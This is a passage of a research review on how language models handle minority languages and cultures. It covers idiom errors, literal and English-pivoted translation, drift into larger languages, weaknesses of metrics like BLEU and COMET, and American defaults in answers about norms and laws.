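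The published results don't establish whether the invented phrases come from English, because they put literal phrases and inventions in one category and don't trace their origins. One model had to find the Persian expression for a person who feels superior to others, which is "a thread spun separately", but it answered "a mouse in a haystack". This resembles the English "needle in a haystack", but Persian has that idiom too, so the model may have garbled a Persian phrase.

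Models also cannot reliably tell whether an idiom exists. Hosseini and colleagues made up 200 Persian expressions, for instance by replacing the moon with the sun in the real proverb "the moon won't stay behind the clouds". Gemma-3 accepted 83% of the fakes as real, and GPT-4.1 accepted 14.5%. The wording of the question mattered a lot. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% when asked whether an expression was fake but only 3.5% when asked whether it was real. The test contained no genuine idioms, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

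When asked for an equivalent idiom in another language, models often translate the original word for word. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose the equivalent from four options, one of which was a literal translation. That option was the most common wrong choice, especially when the answer had to be in a language other than English or Chinese, such as Finnish or Polish. The researchers also had the small model Qwen3-8B write an equivalent idiom. In a sample of 189 usable answers, they judged 53 correct and 60 to be literal translations. When the model also received an English explanation of the idiom, literal translations fell to 6 of 189 and correct answers rose to 123.

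Copying an idiom's wording from one language into another is a fairly pure form of interference, and it seems to happen mainly when the model doesn't know what the idiom means. But the wording comes from the idiom's original language, which may not be the dominant one. When someone asks in Persian for a Persian idiom, the prompt contains no foreign phrase for the model to copy.

Models can also fail idiom tests for reasons that have little to do with idioms. *NorEval* (2025) asked models to complete Norwegian idioms in Bokmål, the main written form of the language, and in Nynorsk, the minority form. Models generally did no better in Bokmål on idioms, though they did on several other tasks. Instruction-tuned models did very badly in both forms. Of 25 Bokmål answers examined from these models, 40% had switched to another language, such as English or Swedish, 28% came from misunderstanding the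 task, and only 4% were straightforward wrong answers. With automatic scoring, all of these would have looked like ignorance of Norwegian idioms.

### Does training on more languages help?

*Wisdom in Unity* (Alomair, Alsubaie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multilingual training helps models recognise figurative language in proverbs. It used 742 proverbs with translations in seven languages, 6,787 texts in all. The languages were Arabic, English, French, German, Russian, Japanese and Spanish, so none is very small. The researchers trained five models to label each text as literal or figurative, always using the proverbs in their source languages and then adding 10%, 50% or 100% of the translations.

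All five models improved, but most of the gain came from the first half of the translations. To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, the researchers added either 300 English examples or 300 examples spread over the six other languages, and tested the models on those six languages. The multilingual examples raised the average score by 3.3 points more than the English ones, though one model showed no reliable difference.

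This supports training on the languages a model will have to handle. It is weaker evidence on whether variety itself helps, because only the multilingual group had examples in the test languages. Performance was also poor. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on macro-F1, which weights the literal and figurative categories equally. The models averaged 0.43 with the English examples and 0.46 with the multilingual ones, and even with all the translations they reached only 0.57 to 0.61.

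Proverbs that depend on cultural knowledge showed the largest gains, between 0.28 and 0.45. This would be encouraging for smaller languages if it held up, but it rests on 109 test texts, and a significance test supported it for only three of the five models. The labels are also a weakness: people labelled 83 proverbs, and software trained on those and other examples labelled the rest. When people checked a sample, they disagreed with the software 18% of the time about whether a proverb was culture-specific, a label the software had given to only 13% of the texts.

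The task also differs from the problem that Yoruba speakers face. A model can learn that "is it fish or crab?" is probably figurative without learning what it means or when a person would say it.

### What models do when they write freely

None of these studies measures how often models use native idioms, or translations of English ones, without being asked to. The closest evidence is limited and comes from research with other aims.

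To make MIDI, Almheiri and colleagues gave GPT-5 each idiom with its meaning in English and asked for a three-turn dialogue ending in the idiom. Native speakers then corrected the dialogues, and had to rewrite nearly all of the text in Yoruba, Emirati Arabic and Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra. Because the prompt supplied the idiom, the problem was in the conversation GPT-5 wrote around it. GPT-5.2, a later version, answered 87.1% of MIDI's Emirati questions correctly, which suggests that a model may understand idioms well in a variety it can barely write.

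The paper doesn't describe what was wrong with the dialogues. They may have sounded English, the Emirati ones may have slipped into standard Arabic, or the writing may have been bad. The share of dialogues rewritten is also a rough measure of quality. When Liu, Koto and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to draft conversations for MAPS, their annotators replaced every English one and kept about a fifth of the German and Indonesian ones. The researchers attributed this to the annotators' individual preferences, since GPT-3.5 was certainly not worse at English.

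Two other studies address closely related questions. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) had models write stories from proverbs in 15 languages, but the prompts supplied the proverbs, so the stories can't show which ones a model would choose. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared large collections of machine-written and human text in English and Czech, and counted repeated four-word sequences. Stock phrases such as *a testament to the* appeared mainly in instruction-tuned models. In Czech, the most frequent sequences came largely from Gemini models that got stuck repeating themselves, in one case writing the word for "against" over and over. These counts measure repetition, and few of the sequences are idioms.

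Counting native, borrowed and invented idioms directly would require native speakers and models to write about the same subjects, and readers to sort every idiom they used. Some would be hard to sort. MAPS gives an Indonesian equivalent of "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree" in which bamboo shoots stay close to their clump. A model that wrote about falling fruit instead might seem to have borrowed from English, but Indonesians also say that fruit falls near its tree.

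Researchers would also have to count missing idioms. A model that has learned few Yoruba idioms may write plain Yoruba without any. Readers would find no mistakes and no idioms imported from English, so they would notice the absence only by comparing the text with what Yoruba speakers had written.

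## What goes wrong in translation into minority languages

Anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against its original, so errors are easier to pin down than in free writing. But the original is also a source of interference, because a model may copy its wording. The main errors arise in different ways, and only some of them are evidence of majority-language bias:

| Error | How it arises | What it suggests |
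|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word translation | The model copies phrases or sentence structure from the original | Bias, if the original is in a dominant language |
| Loss through English | A program translates between two other languages by way of English | Bias, because what English leaves out disappears |
| Missing distinctions | The original is in English, which lacks a distinction that the target language requires | Bias if the model uses one form everywhere, lack of skill if it picks at random |
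| Changed or invented content | The model misreads the original or can barely write the target language | Usually lack of skill, but bias if the changes lean toward the dominant society |
| Wrong-language output | The model does not keep to the requested language | A separate failure, though the wrong language is often the dominant one |
| Drift into a larger relative | The forms of a closely related, larger language are more probable | Bias toward that relative |

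### Translating too literally

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models translate too literally. Five models, including GPT-4, translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three expert translators marked the passages that sounded unnatural because they followed the original too closely. A translation counted as too literal if these passages made up more than 20% of it. On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones were too literal. For Chinese, the rate ranged from 36.0% for a specialised translation model to 76.0% for Mistral-7B.

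In one example, a model translating a German text wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". The German verb *aufwarten* means "offer" here, but the sentence splits it in two, and *warten* alone means "wait". Most of the faults were in sentence structure rather than single phrases.

As with idioms, the copied wording comes from the source language, which here is German. Literal translation therefore makes a smaller language more like English only when the source language is English.

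Models translate stiffly, which is puzzling because they are pretrained on huge amounts of native text. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4 polished its own translations, the share of documents that were too literal fell from 43% to 25%. Asking it for a natural style didn't reliably help, and in one comparison the share rose from 50% to 53%. Llama-3.1-8B also tended to assign lower probabilities to the more literal translations when given them without the originals.

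This suggested that the fault came from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on originals paired with reference translations. Li and colleagues had the translators check a sample of 500 such pairs from a widely used collection. More than a fifth of the text was too literal in 40.4% of the English–Chinese references and 34.2% of the German–English ones. A model trained on them learns to stay close to the original's wording.

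To test this explanation, they trained models on 31,621 pairs with three sets of references. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower values are better in every column. The perplexities are for translations of single sentences.

| References used in training | Perplexity: Chinese | Perplexity: English | Translators' average ranking: Chinese | Translators' average ranking: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
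| Original | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Polishing clearly helped, and it helped much more than new translations by GPT-4, so the gain did not come simply from learning from a stronger model. Filtering out the least natural 20% of the references improved both naturalness and accuracy, but removing too many harmed both.

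The evidence for smaller languages is more limited. After training on polished references, perplexity fell by 22% for translations from English into German, 16% for Russian, 15% for Czech and only 8% for Icelandic, the smallest of the four. No translators judged these results. Polishing also requires a model that can produce better text in the language than the existing references, and for the smallest languages there may not be one.

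### What disappears on the way through English

Far fewer texts pair Telugu with Tamil than pair either language with English. A translation service may therefore use English as a pivot, translating Telugu into English and then the English into Tamil. Any information missing from the English version is unavailable for the Tamil translation.

Suppose someone tells an older neighbour in Telugu, *Mī akka mana ūriki vaccindaṭa*. The English version is "Your sister has come to our town."

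| Telugu | What it expresses | English | Choice in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mī* | "your", polite | your | *uṅkaḷ* (polite) or *uṉ* (familiar) |
| *akka* | older sister | sister | *akkā* (older) or *taṅkai* (younger) |
| *mana* | "our", including the listener | our | *nam* (including the listener) or *eṅkaḷ* (excluding the listener) |
| *-aṭa* | the speaker heard this from someone else | nothing | *-ām* (hearsay) or no ending |

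Linguists call the last distinction evidentiality, the marking of how a speaker knows something. Four choices with two options each give 16 Tamil versions that fit the English, only one of which also fits the Telugu. A direct translation from Telugu could preserve all four distinctions, as in *Uṅkaḷ akkā nam ūrukku vantārām*. A translation through English might produce *Uṉ taṅkai eṅkaḷ ūrukku vantāḷ*. This addresses the older neighbour too familiarly, mentions a younger sister instead of an older one, implies that the neighbour is not from the town, and presents a rumour as fact.

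The annotation guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls the error in the step into English under-translation, which makes the meaning too vague, and the error in the step into Tamil over-translation, which adds detail that the original doesn't support. A careful translator could preserve more of the meaning in English by writing "I hear your older sister has come to our town", but English has no equally simple way to show the polite "your" or the "our" that includes the listener.

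The faulty Tamil sentence contains no English words or word order, but it still passes the direction-of-error test. Translating through English removed distinctions that English doesn't make and kept those it does, such as the past tense of the event and the singular "sister". General weakness in Tamil would probably have damaged both kinds.

A model translating from English has to make the same choices and can only infer them from context. Mistakes of this kind also occur in large languages. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, describe a Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi with my family" that left out "man" and did nothing else to convey the informal tone. Human raters gave it a very low score. Researchers have little data on how often such mistakes occur with kinship terms, evidentiality or the two kinds of "we". WMT (2026), a yearly translation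 competition, listed formal and informal voice among the features it might test.

Pivoting, or translating through English, is often avoidable. Alastruey and colleagues tested a system from Meta on 514 translation directions between languages other than English, mostly pairing a smaller language with a larger one from the same country or region. For most target languages, translating from the larger neighbour was about as difficult as translating from English. They did not compare direct translation with pivoting.

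A model that translates directly could still lose these distinctions if its hidden states are English-like. A useful test would be to count how often a model drops the four distinctions when translating between Telugu and Tamil, and compare that with how often it drops distinctions that English also makes.

### Changed and invented content

Alastruey and colleagues report a translation from Swedish into English in which cucumbers became tomatoes. This error shows poor skill but not bias, because tomatoes have no closer connection to English than cucumbers do. In their other example, the source text said that a daily 5-euro coffee at Starbucks could cost 1,300 euros a year, and the translation changed euros to dollars but kept the numbers. They call this an unnecessary localisation. It moves the text toward the United States, so it resembles a norm default, although one example isn't enough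 to tell how common such changes are.

Translating through a pivot language can also add information that wasn't in the original. Finnish *hän* means both "he" and "she", so a program translating through English usually has to choose one. If the target language also marks gender, the guess will look as if it came from the original.

When models translate into very small languages, they can produce text that looks fluent but that speakers can't understand, or that isn't in the requested language. Readers who don't know the language may not notice.

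### Wrong languages and close relatives

All the models that Alastruey and colleagues tested on translation into very small languages tended to write in the wrong language, sometimes a larger relative of the right one. For example, translations from English into Egyptian Arabic often lost points with human raters because they were in Modern Standard Arabic. Under the direction-of-error test, consistent drift of this kind is evidence of majority-language bias, whereas errors scattered over many languages would suggest that the model hardly knows the requested one.

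In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a model keep its output in the right language. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. For each language, the researchers identified the experts that work mostly on that language and switched them off in five early, five middle or five late layers.

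Switching them off in the late layers strongly affected the output language. The table shows the percentage of output in the right language on a translation test and the percentage of correct answers on a separate maths test.

| Language | Right language: normal | Right language: late experts off | Maths: normal | Maths: late experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 99.7 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
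| Spanish | 93.6 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 91.2 |
| Swahili | 99.1 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 20.4 |
| Japanese | 99.6 | 73.7 | 85.6 | 82.8 |
| Chinese | 99.4 | 65.7 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Bengali | 99.6 | 46.4 | 84.8 | 72.4 |
| German | 95.7 | 21.3 | 88.8 | 90.4 |
| French | 90.8 | 13.1 | 86.4 | 88.0 |

The average share of output in the right language fell from 97.2% to 60.9%. Switching off the same number of language-specific experts in the middle layers made almost no difference. Switching them off in the early layers mainly damaged comprehension, and Swahili maths accuracy dropped to 6.8%.

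Chen and colleagues conclude that without the late experts the model falls back on its dominant language. They report frequent switches to dominant or closely related languages, but don't count how often each language appeared. English was the only language whose share didn't fall, which fits a fallback to English. But the share for Chinese, which also dominates Qwen's training data, fell by a third. French and German fell much further than Swahili, so the smallest languages didn't suffer most.

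In German and French, the model still solved the maths problems but mostly answered in the wrong language, so a model can answer in the wrong language without getting worse at the task. In Bengali and Swahili, it solved fewer problems and also answered in the wrong language more often. The result also fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that the target language takes effect late in the model. But the researchers damaged the model on purpose, so the experiment doesn't explain why an intact model drifts from Egyptian to Modern Standard Arabic.

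The same study found that steering the router in the middle layers toward experts associated with English raised average maths accuracy in six other languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, and in Swahili from 52.8% to 60.0%. These figures come from the steering strength that worked best, so the gain may be smaller in practice. Maths accuracy also doesn't measure whether the wording became more like English.

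### How people rate translations into small languages

Speakers' ratings show that models can translate much better into some small languages than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) compared translations from English into two West African languages, Hausa (58 million speakers) and Fongbe (2.3 million). Three evaluators per language, drawn from a mostly native-speaking group, rated 50 sentences from GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The systems scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 in Hausa and 1.0 to 2.2 in Fongbe. GPT-4o mini did best in Hausa and Gemini in Fongbe. Developers have since released stronger models, so current scores may be higher.

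Alastruey and colleagues report human ratings for 57 translation directions, also out of 5. A score of 2.5 means roughly that a translation usually conveys the core meaning, and a 4 means it is very good. They compared versions of Meta's system with the competing system that had scored best in their automatic tests. "Larger" languages here have at least a million sentences paired with translations.

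| Direction | Competing system | Meta's system |
|---|---|---|
| Larger to larger | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Larger to smaller | 1.61 | 2.99 |
| Smaller to larger | 2.69 | 3.26 |
| Smaller to smaller | 2.66 | 2.96 |

The rows cover different languages, and the last has only eight translation directions, so small differences between rows mean little. But the competing systems did far worse translating from larger into smaller languages than the other way round. They could often translate from a small language but not into it. An automatic test on Bible translations from English into 1,560 languages gave a similar result. Competing models did little better than chance beyond about 300 to 400 languages, while Meta's system stayed above that level for about 1,200.

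Meta's system has at most 8 billion parameters but often matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. Specialised training on many languages can apparently make up for much of the difference in size. Translation still failed almost completely in some directions, including from Spanish to Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

These ratings are also noisy. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), a native speaker of Kokborok, a language of northeast India, gave 50 translations from English an average of 3.64 for meaning and 3.54 for fluency. A native researcher gave them 3.84 and 3.80. Their averages were close, but they agreed on individual sentences barely more often than chance. In the Fongbe study, the evaluators spoke the language very well but rated their own reading at 3 out of 5 and their writing at 2, because few schools teach written Fongbe.

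The low scores mainly show lack of skill. None of these ratings separates English-like errors from others.

### Proverbs and misleading scores

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often use automatic metrics instead. At WMT in 2025, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report human evaluation for half of the 30 language pairs. Three common metrics compare a translation with a human reference:

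- BLEU counts the words and short word sequences that the two share.
- chrF++, which also counts shared characters, is less sensitive to different word endings.
- COMET uses a language model to predict how people would rate the translation, based on the original and the reference.

*Proverbs Run in Pairs* shows where these metrics work poorly. It tested translation between English and each of Bengali, German, Indonesian and Chinese, using proverbs from MAPS. People fluent in both languages corrected the reference translations. The table gives scores obtained with no example in the prompt, averaged over the four languages. NLLB is an older system built only for translation.

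| Model and direction | BLEU: literal proverbs | BLEU: figurative proverbs | COMET: literal proverbs | COMET: figurative proverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, from English | 11.23 | 9.17 | 67.99 | 60.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, from English | 13.61 | 11.20 | 71.62 | 63.45 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, from English | 15.16 | 13.53 | 72.49 | 65.24 |
| NLLB, into English | 15.84 | 14.41 | 62.71 | 59.69 |
| GPT-4o mini, into English | 18.84 | 18.47 | 68.88 | 65.20 |
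| Llama-3.1 70B, into English | 20.85 | 22.35 | 68.77 | 65.29 |

Figurative proverbs were harder to translate from English than literal ones, as measured by both BLEU and COMET. When Llama translated into English, BLEU was higher for figurative proverbs, but COMET was higher for literal ones.

Models translated best between English and German and worst between English and Bengali. The paper attributes this partly to cultural closeness. But German has far more training text than Bengali and is more closely related to English, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of culture. A language that is culturally close to English but has little training text would be a better test.

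The researchers also collected proverbs from film subtitles. Giving the models earlier lines of dialogue helped them translate the proverbs, while giving them an explanation of the proverb made little difference. For figurative proverbs from English, the dialogue raised GPT-4o mini's COMET score from 84.60 to 85.59. This part of the study left out Bengali because there were too few examples.

The metrics gave lower scores to translations with harmless changes of wording. For the reference "The face of a tiger, the heart of a mouse," a version with "look" and "rat" instead of "face" and "mouse" scored 18 points lower on BLEU, 14 lower on chrF++ and 11 lower on COMET than an almost exact copy. "Discipline brings forth filial children" scored 0 on BLEU and 60.10 on COMET against the reference "Spare the rod and spoil the child." The paper treats the two as equivalent, although a reader might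 reasonably object that the first is no longer a familiar proverb.

To find such cases, the researchers searched about 5 million pairs of translations for pairs that another program rated about equally close to the reference but that the metrics scored very differently. They found 22,704, less than 0.5%. The examples show that the metrics can fail badly on proverbs, but not how often.

Giving translations higher scores for matching the reference's wording is a particular problem when measuring majority-language bias. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic metrics also tend to score literal translations higher. Developers who use these scores to choose between models may therefore favour the one that translates more literally.

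In smaller languages, the metrics can fail completely. COMET relies on a language model trained on 100 languages, including Hausa but not Fongbe. When Adjovi and colleagues scored 2,500 Fongbe translations from each of four models, COMET ranked the models in the reverse order of BLEU. The small model Qwen2.5-7B came first on COMET with 0.432 and last on BLEU with 0.53 out of 100. The references were also unreliable. One supposed Fongbe sentence was Chinese written in Latin letters, and another was a string of corrupted characters.

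The problem extends beyond Fongbe. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions*, by Li, Ali and colleagues, compared metrics with more than 12,000 human ratings for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most of the metrics had a correlation below 0.4 with the ratings. The organisers of WMT's 2025 competition ranked systems automatically in Bhojpuri and Maasai using only chrF++, because they did not know whether the other metrics worked in those languages (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

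Many metrics also give good scores to translations in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues reduced this problem by multiplying each score by a language-identification program's confidence that the output was in the requested language. Among metrics that use no reference translation, this raised the best correlation with human ratings from 0.32 to 0.47 for translation from larger into smaller languages. The metrics still missed the drift from Egyptian Arabic into Modern Standard Arabic.

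These difficulties remain when a language model judges the translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) tested such judges on 70 language pairs and found that they had particular trouble noticing when a translation was in the wrong language or regional variety.

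## Whose norms, laws and sources the answers assume

People who ask a chatbot about notice periods or table manners often don't say which country they mean, so the model has to assume one or answer in general terms. If the answer is bad, the model may not know how things work in the user's society, or it may know but have assumed a different society (a norm default). Researchers test for missing knowledge by naming a society in the question, and for norm defaults by naming none. They can also ask in the local language to see whether either result changes.

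### What models know about everyday norms

Eriksson and colleagues surveyed more than 25,000 people in 90 societies about how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, flirting and reading a newspaper, are in 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant. Respondents rated the 150 combinations from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The study compared each society's average ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

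The models had a good idea of what people accept in general. Within a single society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios correlated strongly with the survey (.83 to .87 on average). They knew much less about how societies differ. To measure this, the researchers calculated a ratio for each scenario:

ratio = standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies / standard deviation of the survey averages across societies

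The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, so a ratio of 1 means that the model's differences between societies are as large as the real ones. The four models' average ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49, so their differences between societies were, on average, less than half as large as the real ones.

The models' estimates were also often wrong about which societies are stricter about a behaviour. Across societies, the estimates correlated with the survey at only .23 to .33, or .26 to .40 after correcting for noise in both the estimates and the survey. The correlation varied widely by behaviour. GPT-5's was .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about differences over behaviour they find vulgar.

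None of this is clear evidence of a bias toward the West. The models made smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. On another measure, the models did better for Asian societies than for Western ones. For each point by which a society's rating differed from the average of all societies, GPT-5 reproduced 0.38 points for Asian societies and 0.25 for Western ones. The other three models also reproduced more of the difference for Asian societies, but with overlapping margins of error.

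The survey samples were not representative, and about 70% of participants were students. This probably doesn't explain the weak results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its match with the students' answers.

### Asking in the local language

Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages, using 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The prompts still named the society.

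| Model | Size of differences, English prompts | Local language | Correlation with survey, English prompts | Local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | 58% | .235 | .330 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 72% | .145 | .268 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 82% | .242 | .285 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 58% | .304 | .427 |

The first two columns of figures show the differences between societies in the models' answers, as a percentage of the differences found in surveys. Prompting in the local language increased these differences in every model but improved the correlations only modestly.

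Larger differences between countries are useful only if they match the survey, so the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. When they used each country's own language instead of English, the differences between countries in Claude's estimates grew from 41% to 80% of the surveyed size but matched the survey no better. For each point by which a country differed from the average in the survey, Claude's estimate differed by 0.40 points in English and 0.41 in the local language. The changes in the other models were also too small to distinguish from chance. A prompt in Turkish may shift all of a model's ratings up or down, which would create a difference between Turkey and Germany unrelated to their norms.

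Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clean comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. If a model fully reproduced the difference between the countries, its estimated difference would rise by one point for each point in the survey. The figure was between −0.02 and 0.10 with English prompts and between −0.19 and 0.06 with Arabic ones, so no model recovered the difference in either language. Writing in Arabic doesn't identify which Arab society the user has in mind, and naming the country didn't help in this test.

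### What an American default means

When Eriksson and colleagues asked the models for ratings without naming a society, the ratings were closer to the models' own estimates for the United States than to Americans' real answers. Those real answers ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness. Only Claude's ratings were slightly closer to its estimates for another country, Australia (an average distance of 0.16 points, against 0.17 for the United States).

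"The model has an American default" can therefore mean either that the model answers as it would if the user had asked about the United States, or that it answers as Americans would. The study supports only the first claim. Americans don't necessarily get answers that fit their own norms, and a study that compared a model's default answers only with American survey data could miss the default altogether. The models' estimates for all societies also lie close together, so the default answers are closest to the estimates for the United States by only fractions of a point.

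*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) found a broader English-speaking default. The study gave three models 9,261 situations based on documented norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands over a wrapped present at a birthday party and the model has to advise the host. In Indonesia, the host would normally put it aside to open later. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points, so the models could apply many of the other norms but did not do so by default.

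The models' hidden states gave similar evidence. Adding "United States" to the prompt changed them less than adding any other country did, as one would expect if the models already assumed that country. The more a country's name changed the hidden states, the more it improved the advice (correlations of .49 to .65). The behavioural gap may be somewhat inflated, however, because the norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site that may concentrate on customs that would surprise an Australian.

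Multiple-choice tests can make a model look better adapted to a society than its ordinary answers are. When the country was named, the models picked the local behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, but their freely written advice matched that behaviour only 58% to 75% of the time.

Evidence from creative writing is mixed. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors about time, death, success, family and freedom. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and the researchers collected 20 metaphors for each combination of topic and country condition. They turned the metaphors into vectors that represent their meaning and compared the averages. If the model had an American default, the metaphors written without a country should have been closest to the American ones.

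In six of the 20 comparisons, including three of the four for death, the default metaphors were closer to the American ones. In two, they were closer to the other culture's metaphors, the Japanese ones for success and the Brazilian ones for freedom. The other 12 showed no clear difference. Even the six are hard to interpret. Of the 20 Indian metaphors for death, 17 described a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it. A set this repetitive will be far from almost any varied set, so the default metaphors could be closer to the American ones without being American in content. The study used one model and only English output.

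### American answers to questions in other languages

Those tests mostly used English, where an American default is least surprising. For smaller languages, it matters more whether that default remains when the question is in Korean or Indonesian. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. The questions covered facts such as the emergency phone number, the legal drinking age and the first president.

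An American answer isn't always a sign of bias. The drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian is right. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore subtracted these coincidences:

US bias = share of replies that contain the American answer − share of local answers that happen to match it

Across the 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies contained the American answer, while 26% of local answers matched it. The average bias was therefore 24 percentage points, and it ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4. The replies contained American answers for different reasons:

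| What the reply does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the American answer to a correct local one | A Korean question about the international phone code gets codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
| Picks the local answer that matches the American one | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
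| Replaces the local answer with the American one | A French question about when the constitution was signed gets the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Compares the local answer with the American situation | A Spanish question about verb forms gets a comparison with English | 1.4% |

The 24-point average overstates how often models mislead people. A reply that lists several countries counts as containing the American answer, while the 26% is based on one country at a time. A model that listed every country would score 74 points without favouring any of them. Instruction tuning raised the bias in the models tested, and the increase had a .95 correlation with how many more answers the tuned models listed. The lists still put the United States beside the local answer more often than they put other countries there, but a Korean reader who also sees Korea's code has not been misled. The clearest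 failures are the 6.5% of replies that replaced the local answer.

These failures may persist as models improve. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes were American answers. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and that share was .64. Random errors seem to disappear faster than American ones, which supports treating bias separately from lack of skill. None of the 12 languages is very small, so the results may not hold for a language such as Yoruba.

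The language of a question isn't enough to identify the relevant country. French is an official language in 29 countries, and the models' French replies gave answers for France too often and for Haiti, Congo and Mali too rarely. Differences in population explained part of this pattern.

### Which country's laws

Answers that assume the wrong country do the most harm when the question is about law or public services. Wang and Suresh gave seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, 60 short topics that named no country, such as unemployment insurance or legal protection against discrimination. Each model answered in English and Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, and with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator who could not see the models' names read all 2,520 answers and recorded which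 country's rules each one assumed.

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. Without that instruction, they committed to one country much less often:

| Instruction | Developer | English: US rules | English: no single country | Chinese: Chinese rules | Chinese: no single country |
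|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | 29.2% | 69.6% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| None | Chinese | 16.1% | 74.4% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| One answer only | American | 69.6% | 8.3% | 58.8% | 40.4% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 81.1% | 9.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% |

The headline figures measure which country a model assumes when it is pushed to choose one, not how often it misleads people in ordinary use. With no added instruction, about seven in ten replies to English prompts compared several countries or gave a general answer.

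The American default hardly carried over to Chinese prompts, where replies assumed American rules at most 5.6% of the time in any condition. This is compatible with the results of Mor-Lan and colleagues because the two studies scored lists differently. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every American answer in a list, while Wang and Suresh recorded a reply that listed several countries as assuming no single country. Chinese is also a special case, because models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text, much of it presumably about one country. The audit can't show whether a question in Polish would bring up Polish law as reliably.

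Assuming a country's rules from the language of the question helps someone who asks in Polish from Warsaw, but not a Polish speaker in Chicago. Immigrants and foreign students often write in the language they find easiest while living under another country's laws. A Chinese student in Germany could get Chinese rules when asking in Chinese and American rules when asking in English, and both would be wrong.

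The prompts were bare phrases, which usually contain fewer clues than the questions people normally ask. A second annotator checked 150 of the answers and agreed on 83% of them. Some companies may also add instructions about the user's location that outside researchers can't see.

### The developer's country or the user's language?

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models express the values of the country where their developer is based, and that the language of the prompt makes little difference. This finding seems to contradict the audit.

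Researchers asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on the six cultural dimensions of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Power distance, for example, is how far people accept inequality of power, so a model that agrees that unpaid internships should be banned scores lower on it. On all six dimensions, the difference between the American and Chinese models went in the same direction as the difference between Americans and Chinese people.

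The comparison has two weaknesses. The American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese, so either the developer or the language could have caused the difference. The researchers also used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which makes the groups look further apart than they are.

Negru and colleagues also published scores for all the relevant statements, with every model answering in both languages. Here are three of the six dimensions, on a scale from −2 to 2:

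| Dimension | Language | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | English | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Power distance | Chinese | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
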